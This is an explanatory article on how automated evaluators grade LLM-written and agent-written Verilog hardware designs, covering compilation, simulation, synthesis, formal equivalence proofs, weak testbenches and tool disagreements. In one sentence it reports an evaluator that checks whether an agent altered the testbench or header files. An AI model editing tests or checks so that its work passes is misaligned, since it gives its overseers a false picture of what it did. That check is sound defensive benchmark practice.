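# How LLM coding agents are graded on hardware design tasks

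## What does an evaluator of hardware code have to check?

Engineers design digital chips largely by writing code in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. Software tools then translate the code into logic gates and wiring. Large language models (LLMs) can write this code too, and researchers now build agents in which a model edits files, runs design tools and revises its work. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 such systems for chip design. One dates from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026.

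Comparing these agents, or deciding whether to use their code, requires an evaluator, a program that grades hardware code automatically. The evaluator uses the same tools as human design teams to compile the submitted code, simulate it, translate it into a circuit and sometimes prove it equivalent to a reference design, which is assumed to be correct. No single tool can determine whether a design works, and what each tool misses depends on how hardware code differs from software.

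### Clocks, registers and reset

Digital circuits contain combinational logic, such as adders, which computes its outputs from its present inputs alone, and registers, which store values. A clock signal alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and on each rising edge every register copies the value at its input and holds it until the next rising edge. Register-transfer level (RTL) code describes what a circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle.

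*A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, part of the documentation for the open-source synthesis program Yosys, has a one-line example that shows how hardware code differs from software. The line assigns `a + b` to `y` at every rising clock edge. A simulator executes the assignment when the edge arrives, much as a processor would. In the corresponding circuit, an adder computes the sum all the time, and a register copies the result into `y` at each edge. A design with a thousand such lines has a thousand adders, all working at once.

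Verilog has an assignment operator, `<=`, for this parallel behaviour. It evaluates the right-hand side immediately but delays the update until the end of the time step, so `a <= b; b <= a;` swaps two registers. In most programming languages, the equivalent assignments would leave both variables with the old value of `b`.

The following module is a 4-bit counter. It adds one on every clock cycle and stops at 15, the largest number four bits can hold.

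```verilog
module counter (
    input            clk,
    input            reset,
    output reg [3:0] count
);
    always @(posedge clk)
        if (reset)
            count <= 4'd0;
        else if (count != 4'd15)
            count <= count + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

The `always` line makes the code below it run at each rising edge of `clk`. If `reset` is 1 then, the counter goes to 0. Otherwise it adds one, unless it already holds 15, in which case no assignment applies and the register keeps its value. Without the comparison with 15, the counter would wrap round to 0. The reset is synchronous, so it acts only at a clock edge, whereas an asynchronous reset would act as soon as the signal changed.

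| Clock edge | `reset` | `count` before the edge | `count` after the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | unknown | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 17 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 18 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

The first row shows "unknown" because a register can hold any value when the power comes on. The circuit needs a reset to give it a defined starting point.

A software function is usually correct if it returns the right value. A hardware counter has to show the right value after every clock edge, because neighbouring circuits read it at set times, and a version that runs one cycle late may break them. Some specifications are looser about timing. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build accelerators that run small language models. It compares a design with the reference only when a transaction completes, meaning that the circuit has taken in an input and stored the outcome,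 so the designer can choose the timing in between.

A design with registers can also keep producing correct outputs after its stored values have gone wrong. Wang and colleagues built a small example in which a cache stores each result without waiting for the next module to accept it. When that module is not ready, the cache stores the result twice, and later steps read the extra copy. The stored values are first wrong at transaction 2, the model's numerical scores at transaction 5, and the word fragment it selects at transaction 6. A test that compared only the selected fragments over the first five transactions would pass this design.

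Some legal Verilog has no counterpart in hardware. Commands to wait 35 time units, print a message or read a file are useful for testing a circuit but have no meaning inside one. Synthesis tools accept a subset of the language defined by an IEEE standard, and Yosys does not support the features that the standard lists as non-synthesisable. Loops are acceptable only if the tool can unroll them completely, because each iteration becomes its own circuitry. Other code becomes a circuit, but perhaps not the intended one. If a block of combinational logic assigns a signal under one condition but not otherwise, the signal must keep its old value the rest of the time, so the tool adds a storage element called a latch. Many synthesis tools warn about latches because they often result from careless code. The counter also omits an alternative, but this is harmless because a clocked register already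 holds its value.

### What each tool establishes

**Compilation and elaboration.** Icarus Verilog, a widely used open-source simulator, first expands macros and parses the source text, then elaborates the design. Its documentation describes a module as a type and elaboration as the step that creates instances of it. Elaboration starts from the top module, creates every module instance inside it, and continues down to primitive gates and statements. A reference to an undefined module causes an error at this stage. Code that passes both steps is legal and the modules it uses exist, but it may still behave incorrectly. For example, a counter that counts down when it should count up will still compile. Lint tools go slightly further and flag legal but suspicious code.

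In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) gave several models a compiler and a simulator and sorted the failed runs by cause. In the largest group, between 50% and 96% of failures depending on the model and its set-up, the agent finished normally but its solution was wrong. With the basic set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the compiler in 80.7% of its correct runs and 72.4% of its incorrect ones. It used the simulator in 27.2% of its correct runs and 7.8% of its incorrect ones. Easier tasks may account for part of this correlation, but it is consistent with what the tools can show, since a compiler detects invalid code and a simulator can reveal that valid code behaves incorrectly.

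**Simulation.** A simulator runs the design with a testbench, which is code that sets the design's inputs and compares its outputs with expected values. For the counter, a testbench would toggle the clock, hold `reset` at 1 through the first edge, release it, and check `count` after every later edge. A short testbench in the Icarus Verilog documentation feeds 81 into a square-root circuit and prints 9, but leaves the reader to judge whether the answer is right. An evaluator needs the 9 in advance, or a reference that computes it. Simulation shows how the design behaves only on the inputs and cycles that the testbench covers, so a test that ends ten cycles after reset can't distinguish a counter that stops at 15 from one that wraps round to 0.

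Simulators also differ in how they treat unknown values. In Icarus Verilog, each bit can be 0, 1, x for unknown or z for a disconnected wire. Verilator, which checks a design for suspicious code and translates it into C++ for fast simulation, is mostly a two-state simulator, according to its *Input Languages* documentation. With only 0 and 1 available, a counter whose reset does not work can still appear to start correctly at 0. Two-state simulation is faster and is enough for much functional testing, but finding initialisation bugs requires four states, according to Antmicro's *Initial support for four state logic in Verilator* (2026), which describes early work on adding them. The main commercial simulators are VCS from Synopsys and Xcelium from Cadence.

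A formal tool can try to prove that two circuits are identical instead of testing inputs one by one. YosysHQ's *Symbolic model checking* defines equivalence checking this way. The proof covers all inputs, including those that no testbench author thought of, but it needs a reference design and holds only under the method's assumptions.

One of the equivalence commands in Yosys shows how much those assumptions can matter. Let r(t) and s(t) be the outputs of the reference and the submission in cycle t, given the same inputs. The command proves a statement of this form:

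if r = s in cycles t, t+1, …, t+N−1, then r = s in cycle t+N.

Circuits that have agreed for N cycles in a row will therefore never diverge, but they may never agree for N cycles in the first place. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* calls this a "weak definition" of equivalence and recommends simulation to gain confidence that the circuits start out in agreement after reset. For example, two counters with no reset that wrap round after 15, one starting at 0 and the other at 5, satisfy the statement because they would stay equal if they were ever equal, yet their outputs never match.

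A cycle-by-cycle proof can also be too strict. If the specification allows a result to arrive a cycle later than it does in the reference, a correct submission that takes the extra cycle may count as different.

**Synthesis.** Synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of basic components and their connections. For a custom chip (an ASIC), the components are standard cells from the manufacturer's library. For a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture, they are mainly small look-up tables. Yosys is the usual open-source tool. A successful run shows that the target technology can implement the circuit, and it gives a component count and an early estimate of speed. Synthesis does not check the code against the specification, so the wrapping counter passes as easily as the correct one. The Yosys primer stresses that simulators, synthesis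 tools and formal tools must interpret the code in the same way, down to details such as the rules for signed arithmetic. Otherwise a design may pass in simulation but become a circuit that behaves differently.

**Placement and routing.** A netlist does not specify where components go on the chip, so placement gives each one a position and routing selects the wires that connect them. Once the wire delays are known, the tools can calculate the fastest clock at which the circuit works reliably. Results from synthesis can change at this step. Wang and colleagues asked agents to make correct designs at least 5% faster with at most 2% more look-up tables, and 569 attempts succeeded by the evaluator's figures. After placement and routing, 74 of those no longer met the criterion, while 33 attempts that had previously failed now met it. Good timing is not evidence that a circuit functions correctly,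 because placement and routing preserve any faults in the netlist.

### The agent and the evaluator

In one-shot generation, a model receives the specification and any relevant files in a single prompt and returns its code in a single answer, so it cannot find out whether the code compiles. An agent works in a loop. In Yubeaton and colleagues' system, the software around the model sends it the task and instructions. The software then runs any tool calls in the model's reply and returns the results, repeating these steps until the model signals that it has finished.

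On the counter task, an agent might list the files, read the specification, write the module and compile it. It might write a small testbench, discover that the count wraps round after 15, add the missing comparison, simulate again and submit. Larger tasks follow the same pattern but take longer. For one accelerator in AIChipBench, each attempt is limited to 12 hours and 420 tool calls. A single clean pass of validation and synthesis on the reference design takes 162 minutes, so an agent has to limit how often it runs these checks.

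*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents CVDP, a benchmark of 783 problems. Of these, 617 are for one-shot answers and 166 are for agents, which work inside an isolated container with tools. Grading uses open-source tools where possible and Xcelium for some verification tasks.

The literature uses the word "harness" for two things. In CVDP, the "test harness" is the hidden program that checks a submission, unlike the testbench, which a model may read or write. Liu and colleagues use "agent harness" for the runtime layer around a model that supplies context, memory, control flow and access to tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first an "evaluation harness" and the second an "agent harness (or scaffold)". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) also separates an agent's scaffolding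 (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) from its harness (the loop that calls the model and executes its tool calls). The terms "evaluator" for the program that grades and "agent scaffold" for all the software that runs the model avoid the ambiguity.

A score describes a model together with its scaffold. Yubeaton and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same CVDP agentic problems in different setups. It solved 47.4% when they put all the files into one prompt and asked for one answer, and 42.4% when it worked through their basic scaffold, with tools. Stricter instructions about reading files, planning and verifying raised the scaffold result to 47.6%.

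### False accepts and false rejects

An evaluator can pass a wrong design (a false accept) or fail a correct one (a false reject). False accepts make an agent look better than it is, and false rejects make it look worse. For example, the wrapping counter is falsely accepted if the testbench stops after ten cycles. The correct counter is falsely rejected if the testbench expects `count` to be 0 before the first clock edge. The counter has not yet reset at that point, so a four-state simulator reports `x` and the comparison fails.

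Unclear task descriptions also cause false rejects. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without specifying a file path, but the tests require a particular one, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. Similarly, if a hardware specification doesn't name the module but the testbench instantiates `counter`, a correct design called `count4` would fail at elaboration, before simulation begins.

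Developers can estimate how often an evaluator accepts defective designs and rejects correct ones by running it on designs whose status they already know. Wang and colleagues ran their complete evaluator on 48 designs with known defects that they had held back during development. It rejected 43 and wrongly accepted five, and it accepted every correct design in the comparison. The public tests alone, which agents can run while they work, rejected only three of the 48.

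## Which checks does an evaluator run, and in what order?

Most evaluators run their checks in a fixed sequence and stop at the first failure. For a task that asks for a single Verilog module, the sequence looks roughly like this:

```
grade(answer, task):
    code = extract_code(answer)
    top  = the module named task.module_name,
           or else the first module in code
    if code does not parse:                        fail "parse"
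    if code + task.testbench does not elaborate:   fail "elaborate"
    log = simulate(code + task.testbench, limit = 30 s)
    if the simulation ran out of time:             fail "timeout"
    if read_verdict(log) is not PASS:              fail "simulate"
    if synthesise(code, top, limit = 30 s) fails:  fail "synthesise"
    pass

read_verdict(log):
    for each line in log:
        if the line has a failure signal:   return FAIL
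        if the line has the pass string:    return PASS
    return FAIL
```

Two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern for later ones. One of them, *RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), sets three goals for each of 30 designs, which range from an 8-bit adder to a simple processor. A design meets the syntax goal if Design Compiler, a commercial synthesis tool from Synopsys, turns it into a netlist without syntax errors. It meets the functionality goal if it passes a testbench in the VCS simulator. For the quality goal, the evaluator compares the design's power, speed and area with those of an engineer's version. Each model gave five answers per design. GPT-4 met the syntax goal in 81% of its answers, and at least one of its answers passed the testbench for 15 of the 30 designs. These two figures don't show how often code that meets the syntax goal fails the testbench, because the first is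 a share of answers and the second is a number of designs.

*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) uses 156 problems from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog. Its evaluator runs only the Icarus Verilog simulator. It feeds the same inputs to the answer and to a reference module, then compares their outputs. If the circuit has registers, it compares them at clock edges; otherwise, it compares them whenever an input changes. Some inputs are hand-written patterns and others are random, with the random ones lasting from a few hundred cycles for simple problems to several thousand for complex ones.

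The original VerilogEval reported only whether an answer passed, failed or timed out. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and colleagues, 2024) added a script that searches the Icarus output for keywords and sorts failures into eight compile-time and three run-time classes.

### Extracting the code and finding the top module

The evaluator has to extract the code from a model's response, which often contains other text. One VerilogEval problem asks for eight flip-flops, or one-bit registers. Pinckney, Batten and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B solved it in all 20 attempts when the prompt contained one worked example. With two examples it failed all 20, because it added an English explanation that the compiler could not read as Verilog. RTL-Coder, a small model trained for hardware code, left out the white space after `endmodule` and often repeated blocks of code. Pinckney's team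 changed its extraction script to match the one RTL-Coder's developers used, and used the new script for the other models too.

Some scripts go further and repair the code. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows*, Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues (2026) tested small open models with a script that corrects the module name, enforces the required list of ports and converts SystemVerilog keywords to older Verilog. The script raised the share of answers with valid syntax from 20% to 60%. The resulting score measures the model and the script together, so someone using the model alone would get worse code.

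In *Benchmarking Agentic HLS Design Tasks With HLS-Eval*, Abi-Karam and Hao (2026) graded agents on high-level synthesis (HLS), in which a tool generates RTL from C or C++. An agent produces files instead of a chat answer, so their evaluator takes the final design from an output directory. It checks that the agent has not altered the testbench or header files, then compiles the design, runs the testbench and calls the HLS tool.

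The evaluator also needs the name of the top module, where elaboration and synthesis start. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models on 202 tasks from VerilogEval and RTLLM in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*. Files for the RTLLM tasks often define helper modules before the main one, so their evaluator removes comments, looks for the module named in the task, and uses the first module in the file only if it can't find a match.

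A correct counter file might open with the comment "this module counts to 15", followed by a helper module `add_one` and then `counter`. A script that takes the word after the first `module` would try to synthesise `counts` with Yosys, but no such module exists. A script that skips comments but takes the first real module would synthesise only `add_one` and report the adder's size instead of the counter's. Either error would affect the model's score, even though the evaluator caused it.

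### Compiling a faulty counter

Suppose a version of the counter has two faults. Its header declares `output [3:0] count` without the word `reg`, and the comparison with 15 is missing. Without `reg`, `count` is a wire, and a clocked block cannot assign to a wire. The code is grammatical Verilog, so it parses, but elaboration fails. VerilogEval has a class for this mistake, "Reg Declared as Wire".

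The evaluator stops there, so nobody learns that the counter also wraps round to 0. That second fault appears only if the agent adds `reg` and resubmits. The same effect distorts statistics. Pinckney, Batten and colleagues point out that compile errors mask run-time errors, because code that does not compile never runs. A model may show fewer run-time errors than before only because more of its code fails to compile.

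A compiler message can also hide a deeper mistake. Another VerilogEval problem asks for a circuit that counts the ones in a three-bit input, which needs no clock. Given no examples, Llama 3 70B failed all 20 attempts with an unknown-signal error for `clk`. The underlying mistake was that the model had treated a combinational problem as one with registers. Keyword classes therefore describe symptoms, and someone has to read the code to find the cause.

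### Simulating under a time limit

The next counter has the right header and behaviour, but it computes its next value with a loop that uses an extra four-bit variable, `n`.

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)
        count <= 4'd0;
    else begin
        n = 4'd0;
        while (n <= count && n != 4'd15)
            n = n + 4'd1;
        count <= n;
    end
```

At each clock edge, `n` starts from 0 and rises until it is one more than `count` or reaches 15. The outputs match the correct counter's in every cycle, so this version passes simulation.

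Simulation needs a time limit because a small code change can cause an infinite loop. Without the condition `n != 4'd15`, the loop would work until `count` reached 15. Then `n` would wrap from 15 to 0 without ever exceeding `count`, so the loop would never end. Simulated time would stop, and the testbench would never reach its next check.

Chakravertty and colleagues limit compilation and simulation to 30 seconds each. The average simulation in their last benchmark run took 0.07 seconds, so the limit is ample for small designs. Larger designs need longer limits, and results near the limit can depend on the machine's speed. A timeout can mean that a design would never finish or that it is just slow, which is a reason to report timeouts separately from wrong outputs.

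Simulation also fails if the design and the testbench use different interfaces. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) compares several languages in which a model can describe hardware, including C for the HLS tool Bambu. The models wrote valid C, and Bambu converted it to Verilog in the vast majority of cases. But the generated modules use start and done signals that the standard testbenches do not handle, and most of these designs failed simulation. The low score for C therefore mostly reflects a mismatch between tools. Up to two rounds of repair fixed 33% of the failing designs written directly in Verilog but under 2% of those written in C.

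### Reading the verdict

An evaluator that relies on a simulator's exit status, the number a program returns when it ends, can accept failing designs. By convention 0 means success, but some simulators also return 0 after an error. The blog post *simulator exit status* (2024) reports that Questa returned 0 after `$fatal`, the SystemVerilog command that reports an unrecoverable error and ends the simulation, while Xcelium returned a nonzero status. Both commercial simulators returned 0 when the testbench reported an error through UVM, a common library for building testbenches.

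The usual alternative is to search the log. Suppose a testbench prints a line for every mismatch but always prints "Test finished: PASS" when it reaches the end. A script that looks only for "PASS" would accept the wrapping counter. Fu and colleagues use a stricter rule they call fail-first matching, in which a design passes only if the log contains an explicit pass string and no failure signal before it. The function `read_verdict` above follows this rule.

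The pass string is necessary because a log without errors may come from a test that never ran. Some models put `$finish`, the command that ends a simulation, inside the design. The simulation can then end before the testbench has compared anything, and a script that looked only for failures would report success. The search for failures also has to be specific, because a search for "fail" would reject a correct design whose log ends with "0 failures".

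The blog post describes a similar solution for Questa, in which a script reads the simulator's summary file and reports success only if the file exists and records zero errors for every step.

### What fails at synthesis

The counter with the `while` loop passes simulation but fails in Yosys, which cannot unroll the loop because the number of repetitions depends on the value of `count`.

Fu and colleagues counted how often models produce code that Icarus parses but Yosys cannot synthesise. They report 195 cases in 32,320 attempts (32 models, 202 tasks and five attempts per task), or 0.6%. The rate must be higher among designs that reached Yosys, because the total includes answers that did not parse.

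| Cause of the synthesis failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Syntax error that Yosys reports after Icarus has accepted the code | 59 |
| Reference to an undefined module | 50 |
| Construct that has no circuit, such as a loop without a fixed bound | 41 |
| Simulation command such as `$display` or `$finish` inside the design | 14 |
| Synthesis longer than 30 seconds | 14 |
| Illegal nesting, such as one `always` block inside another | 11 |
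| Other causes | 6 |

The three most common causes account for 150 of the 195 cases, and two of them depend partly on how the evaluator works. A late syntax error means that one tool accepted code that another rejected. The code may be illegal, or it may use a legal feature that Yosys does not support, so a different pair of tools would give a different count. An evaluator that elaborates the design in Icarus before synthesis would record an undefined module as a compile error instead. The 41 cases in the third row are closest to the problem illustrated by the `while` counter.

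Fu and colleagues also compared proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Late syntax errors made up 46% of the proprietary models' failures. Among open-weight models, undefined modules made up 40% and constructs with no circuit equivalent 29%. Fu and colleagues suggest that open-weight models learned from more code written only for simulation, but note that their data cannot establish the cause. One model, Mistral-Nemo, produced 57 of the 92 open-weight failures, mostly of those two kinds, so the pattern may not apply to the other open-weight models.

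The synthesis target also affects the result. In *From Natural Language to Silicon*, depending on the source language, 83% to 100% of the designs that passed simulation also passed a flow for the iCE40, a family of small FPGAs. The few C designs that passed simulation all passed on the iCE40, but only 47% of them passed on the ECP5, another FPGA family. The paper attributes the difference to how the two synthesis back ends handle Verilog generated by an HLS tool. "Synthesisable" therefore means little unless the evaluator's documentation names the tool and the target.

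### Why the order matters

Evaluators usually run quick checks first to save time. The saving is negligible for small tasks. In Chakravertty and colleagues' last run, compilation took 0.13 seconds on average and simulation 0.07, while the model took 3.5 seconds to write the code. The saving matters much more for designs like the AIChipBench accelerator, whose checks take hours.

Code must compile before a simulator can run it. Simulation and synthesis do not depend on each other, though, and evaluators differ on which comes first. *TuRTLe* (Garcia-Gasulla, Albertí-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) combined several benchmarks in one evaluator that simulates before it synthesises, while Fu and colleagues synthesise first. Evaluators also differ in what they mean by "syntax".

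| Evaluator | Order of checks | What a valid syntax result means |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, RTLLM | Syntax, simulation, quality | Design Compiler produces a netlist |
| Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, VerilogEval | Compilation, simulation | Icarus compiles the code |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, TuRTLe | Compilation, simulation, synthesis, quality | Icarus compiles the code together with its testbench |
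| Fu and colleagues | Parsing, synthesis, simulation, quality | Icarus parses the code |
| Chakravertty and colleagues | Lint, simulation, synthesis | Verilator finds no errors |

Several of these evaluators would grade the `while` counter differently from one another. VerilogEval has no synthesis step, so it would accept the counter. TuRTLe would pass it on syntax and function but fail it on synthesis. Fu and colleagues' evaluator would record a synthesis failure and give no credit for the correct behaviour. RTLLM counts any design that Design Compiler rejects as a syntax failure, even if a simulator can run it without errors.

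The order also changes what a synthesis rate measures. In TuRTLe, a design that fails one stage fails all later ones, so a model's synthesis score cannot exceed its functional score. Chakravertty and colleagues report the two separately. In their last run, 66.7% of the designs were synthesisable but only 51.8% passed simulation. TuRTLe's rule would have capped the synthesis score for the same designs at 51.8%. An evaluator can keep the separate synthesis rate by running both checks on every design that compiles, and still require both for a pass.

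All the evaluators that measure quality do so last, since a small, fast circuit is useless if it computes the wrong result. For example, Fu and colleagues' Hardware Quality Index is zero for any design that fails an earlier check.

### Tool versions and disagreements between simulators

Evaluators commonly run inside a container, a packaged environment with fixed tool versions and limited access to the rest of the machine. Access is limited because simulation executes code that a model wrote. In NVlabs' *verilog eval*, the public code for VerilogEval, the developers disabled the line that runs the simulator so that users have to read a security warning before enabling it. The installation instructions also specify one exact revision of the Icarus source code. Chakravertty and colleagues list Icarus 12.0, Verilator 5.038 and Yosys 0.58, and provide a container with the tools installed.

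Fixing tool versions makes a result repeatable, but the chosen simulator may still be wrong. Zheng, Qu and Lyu (2026), in *GI-RTL-Fuzz*, had a language model write designs with rarely used features of the hardware language and compared how Icarus, Verilator and the commercial simulator ModelSim handled them. They found 16 bugs, 15 of them previously unknown. The standard allows `~&` only with one operand, but Verilator accepted `a ~& b`, which the other two simulators rejected. An evaluator based on Verilator would therefore let this illegal expression through. Icarus rejected `label: begin ... end`, a valid way of labelling a block of code that the other two accepted, so an evaluator based on Icarus would fail a correct design that used it.

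Simulators can also accept the same code and compute different outputs. In one case, a combinational block contained `result = a + accum;` followed by `accum = b;`. The standard requires the statements to run in that order, so `result` should use the old value of `accum`. Verilator used the new value and computed `a + b`, without a warning.

Simulators can also give different results when none of them is at fault. If two `always` blocks assign different values to one register at the same clock edge, the standard doesn't specify which assignment happens first, so the register may end up with either value. None of the three simulators warned about this. A design with such a race can pass in one simulator and fail in another, so a pass is not evidence that the circuit will work.

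Simulators sometimes also disagree on code that isn't deliberately odd. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write designs without steering it towards rare features, the simulators still produced different outputs for 23 of 862 designs. Running a second simulator would reveal such cases, but someone would have to determine whether the design or a tool was at fault.

Developers can catch some evaluator errors by submitting the reference design as if it were an answer, since it should always pass. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) reports that automatically generated testbenches rejected 0.3% of the reference designs, because of problems with Icarus and the random inputs, while testbenches written by the language model DeepSeek-V3 rejected 7.6%. The same test is useful for synthesis. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had to correct the reference designs for six VerilogEval problems because of synthesis issues,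 which had not mattered while the benchmark only simulated the designs.

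## Does passing simulation show that a design is correct?

A testbench that accepts the reference design may also accept wrong designs. The wrapping counter from the first section is a simple case:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)
        count <= 4'd0;
    else
        count <= count + 4'd1;
```

After reset, this counter and the correct one both count from 0 to 15 over the first 15 clock edges at which `reset` is 0. After the 16th, the correct counter still shows 15, but this one shows 0. The ten-cycle test accepts both because it ends before the 16th edge.

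### What a testbench can miss

A testbench detects a fault only if its inputs trigger the fault and the wrong value reaches an output that it checks. The ten-cycle test fails the first condition. A test that only performs additions on an arithmetic unit would miss faults in subtraction for the same reason. In *RTL-BenchLS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to restore the missing overflow flag of an 8-bit adder that can also subtract. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the textbook formula for addition, which is wrong for subtraction.

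Even a long test can miss a bug if the testbench doesn't check the output while it is wrong. Suppose a counter should stop at 15 but wraps to 0 instead, and a testbench runs it from 0 for 31 enabled clock edges but compares only the final value. The counter is wrong after edges 16 to 30, but it reaches 15 again at edge 31, so the test passes.

Simulators can report coverage, the share of a design that a test has exercised. Line coverage counts the lines that ran, and the ten-cycle test runs every line of both counters. But branch coverage can show that the test never reached the case in the correct counter where `count` is already 15. The wrapping counter has no such case, so its branch coverage is complete. Coverage of the submission therefore can't reveal code that the agent left out, which is a reason to measure coverage on the reference as well.

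In *AutoVeriFix*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a Python model of each circuit and a set of test inputs, and asked for more inputs until they ran at least 85% of the model's lines. On the second version of RTLLM, 28.4% of the designs that passed the initial tests were wrong. With the extra inputs, this fell to 7.6%. Some wrong designs still passed even though average line coverage was 91%, but a few of them may have passed because the Python model was wrong, as 6% of the models were.

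Even established benchmarks can have weak testbenches. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) inserted small faults into 46 reference designs from the same version of RTLLM and ran the benchmark's own testbenches on the faulty copies. The median testbench caught 74% of the faults in its design, and 33 of the 46 caught fewer than 95%. The testbench for an 8-bit adder missed the only fault inserted in that design, which inverted the sum. The median was lowest, at 61%, among the one-third of designs with the most places to insert a fault.

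### Testbenches against proofs in NotSoTiny

*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis et al., 2025) compared testbenches with formal proofs on designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that manufactures small chips for researchers and engineers. Each task removes one module from a project and asks a model to recreate it from the rest of the code, without a written specification. The benchmark adds new designs over time to limit overlap with training data.

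The projects' own testbenches accepted 95% to 97% of the answers that were valid Verilog. Under formal equivalence checking, the best models scored about 20%. These were open models from 2025, answering in one attempt without tools, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the gap between the two checks will stay relevant for longer.

The first percentage covers only valid code, while the second covers all answers. For the top model, Qwen3-Coder, 86.8% of answers were valid and 23.4% were provably equivalent to the original module. So about 27% of its valid answers were provably equivalent, still far below 95%.

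The testbenches were weak on both conditions. Median coverage was about 67%, on a score that combines lines, branches, conditions, signal changes and state machines. The median project had one assertion, a statement that compares a result with an expected value. Only about 26% of the testbenches had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage. Counting assertions is a crude measure, because one assertion inside a loop can check thousands of cycles, but many of these tests checked very little.

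Not every answer in the gap is a false accept. A new module might differ from the original only on inputs that the rest of the chip never sends, so the project would still work. Some correct answers may also have failed the proof for reasons discussed below. The result is specific to tests that project owners wrote for their own chips. On CVDP, whose tests were written to grade models, more than half of the valid answers failed.

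In *NoTB*, Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the same designs using formal proofs and using simulation. They collected answers to 70 CVDP tasks from four model families, grouped the answers that behaved alike, and accepted a task's largest group if it included answers from all four families. With formal proofs, 18 of the 19 accepted groups were correct. With simulation, 84% were correct when Gemini or GPT wrote the testbenches, but only 43% when Claude wrote them. For one task, an encoder for network data, the Claude tests grouped four wrong designs with sixteen correct ones because none of the test inputs made their outputs differ.

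In the one wrong group among the 19, all four model families had produced the same incorrect behaviour, and the tool had proved their designs equivalent. A proof of equivalence shows that a design is correct only if the design it is compared with is correct.

### How an equivalence check works

The tool first combines the two designs into a circuit called a miter. The miter sends the same inputs to both designs and has an output that becomes 1 whenever they disagree. For the counters, it would look like this:

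```verilog
module miter (input clk, input reset, output differ);
    wire [3:0] r, s;
    counter_ref ref_copy (.clk(clk), .reset(reset), .count(r));
    counter_sub sub_copy (.clk(clk), .reset(reset), .count(s));
    assign differ = (r != s);
endmodule
```

The method is simplest for circuits without registers. The tool translates the miter's gates into Boolean constraints and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. If R(x) and S(x) are the outputs of the reference and the submission for input x, the query is:

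is there an input x for which R(x) ≠ S(x)?

If the solver proves that no input makes the two designs differ, they are equivalent. Otherwise it returns an input on which they differ, which an engineer can then simulate. Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 combinations, far too many to simulate, but a solver can often determine whether the designs are equivalent without trying each one.

For example, one task in *VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues, 2025), a dataset and benchmark graded by formal proof, asks for the logical XOR of two 4-bit numbers, `a` and `b`. The reference computes `!(a & b) && (a | b)`. The model's answer first reduces each number to a single bit that is 1 if the number is nonzero, then takes the XOR of those bits. With `a` = 1 and `b` = 2, the numbers have no 1 bits in the same position, so the reference gives 1. Both numbers are nonzero, so the model's answer gives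 0, and the formal check reports a mismatch.

The paper counts this as an error in the generated code. But a logical XOR is normally 0 when both inputs are nonzero, so the error seems to be in the reference.

### Adding registers

For circuits with registers, one solution is to copy the circuit once for each time step, feed the register values from each copy into the next, and check whether the outputs can differ at any step. The VeriThoughts script does this for 50 steps, starting with every register at 0.

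A 50-step check is enough to catch the 4-bit wrapping counter. It would miss the same bug in an 8-bit counter that should stop at 255, because the output first goes wrong after the 256th enabled clock edge.

The all-zero start can also cause correct designs to be rejected. Some state machines use one register bit per state, with exactly one bit set at any time, so all zeros is not a valid state. The script does not force a reset first, so the solver may find a difference that could never occur after a reset.

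Induction removes the limit on the number of steps. The solver checks whether the circuits can disagree right after agreeing for k cycles in a row, starting from any state rather than a fixed one. If they can't, they will never diverge once they have agreed for k cycles. For the two 8-bit counters, the solver can start shortly before 255 and find the disagreement there, so the proof correctly fails.

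### What the proof in NotSoTiny establishes

Ghorab and colleagues use two Yosys commands, `equiv_simple` for logic without registers and `equiv_induct` for the rest, with k = 30. They describe the induction as a base case, in which both designs start from reset and give identical outputs, and a step that extends the agreement one cycle at a time. They conclude that a successful proof covers all reachable states up to a bounded depth.

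The guarantee in YosysHQ's documentation is weaker. `equiv_induct` shows that the circuits stay in agreement once they have agreed for N cycles, but not that they agree after reset.

The source code of `equiv_induct`, by Claire Xenia Wolf, matches the documentation. Its "base case" stage only requires the solver to find one run, from any starting state, in which the compared signals agree, and that state need not be connected to reset. The Yosys developers make the same point in YosysHQ's *Use sat -tempinduct and comments for why equiv_opt not sufficient*, a change to one of their own tests. They explain in a comment that `equiv_induct` covers only the induction half of the proof, so the test uses a different command that also proves the base case.

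This gap closes if one cycle of reset sets every register in both designs to a fixed value. The solver has found at least one run in which the designs agree, and the induction shows that they continue to agree whatever inputs follow, including a reset. The designs must therefore also agree after reset. The gap remains for registers that the reset does not set, which are common in memories and data pipelines.

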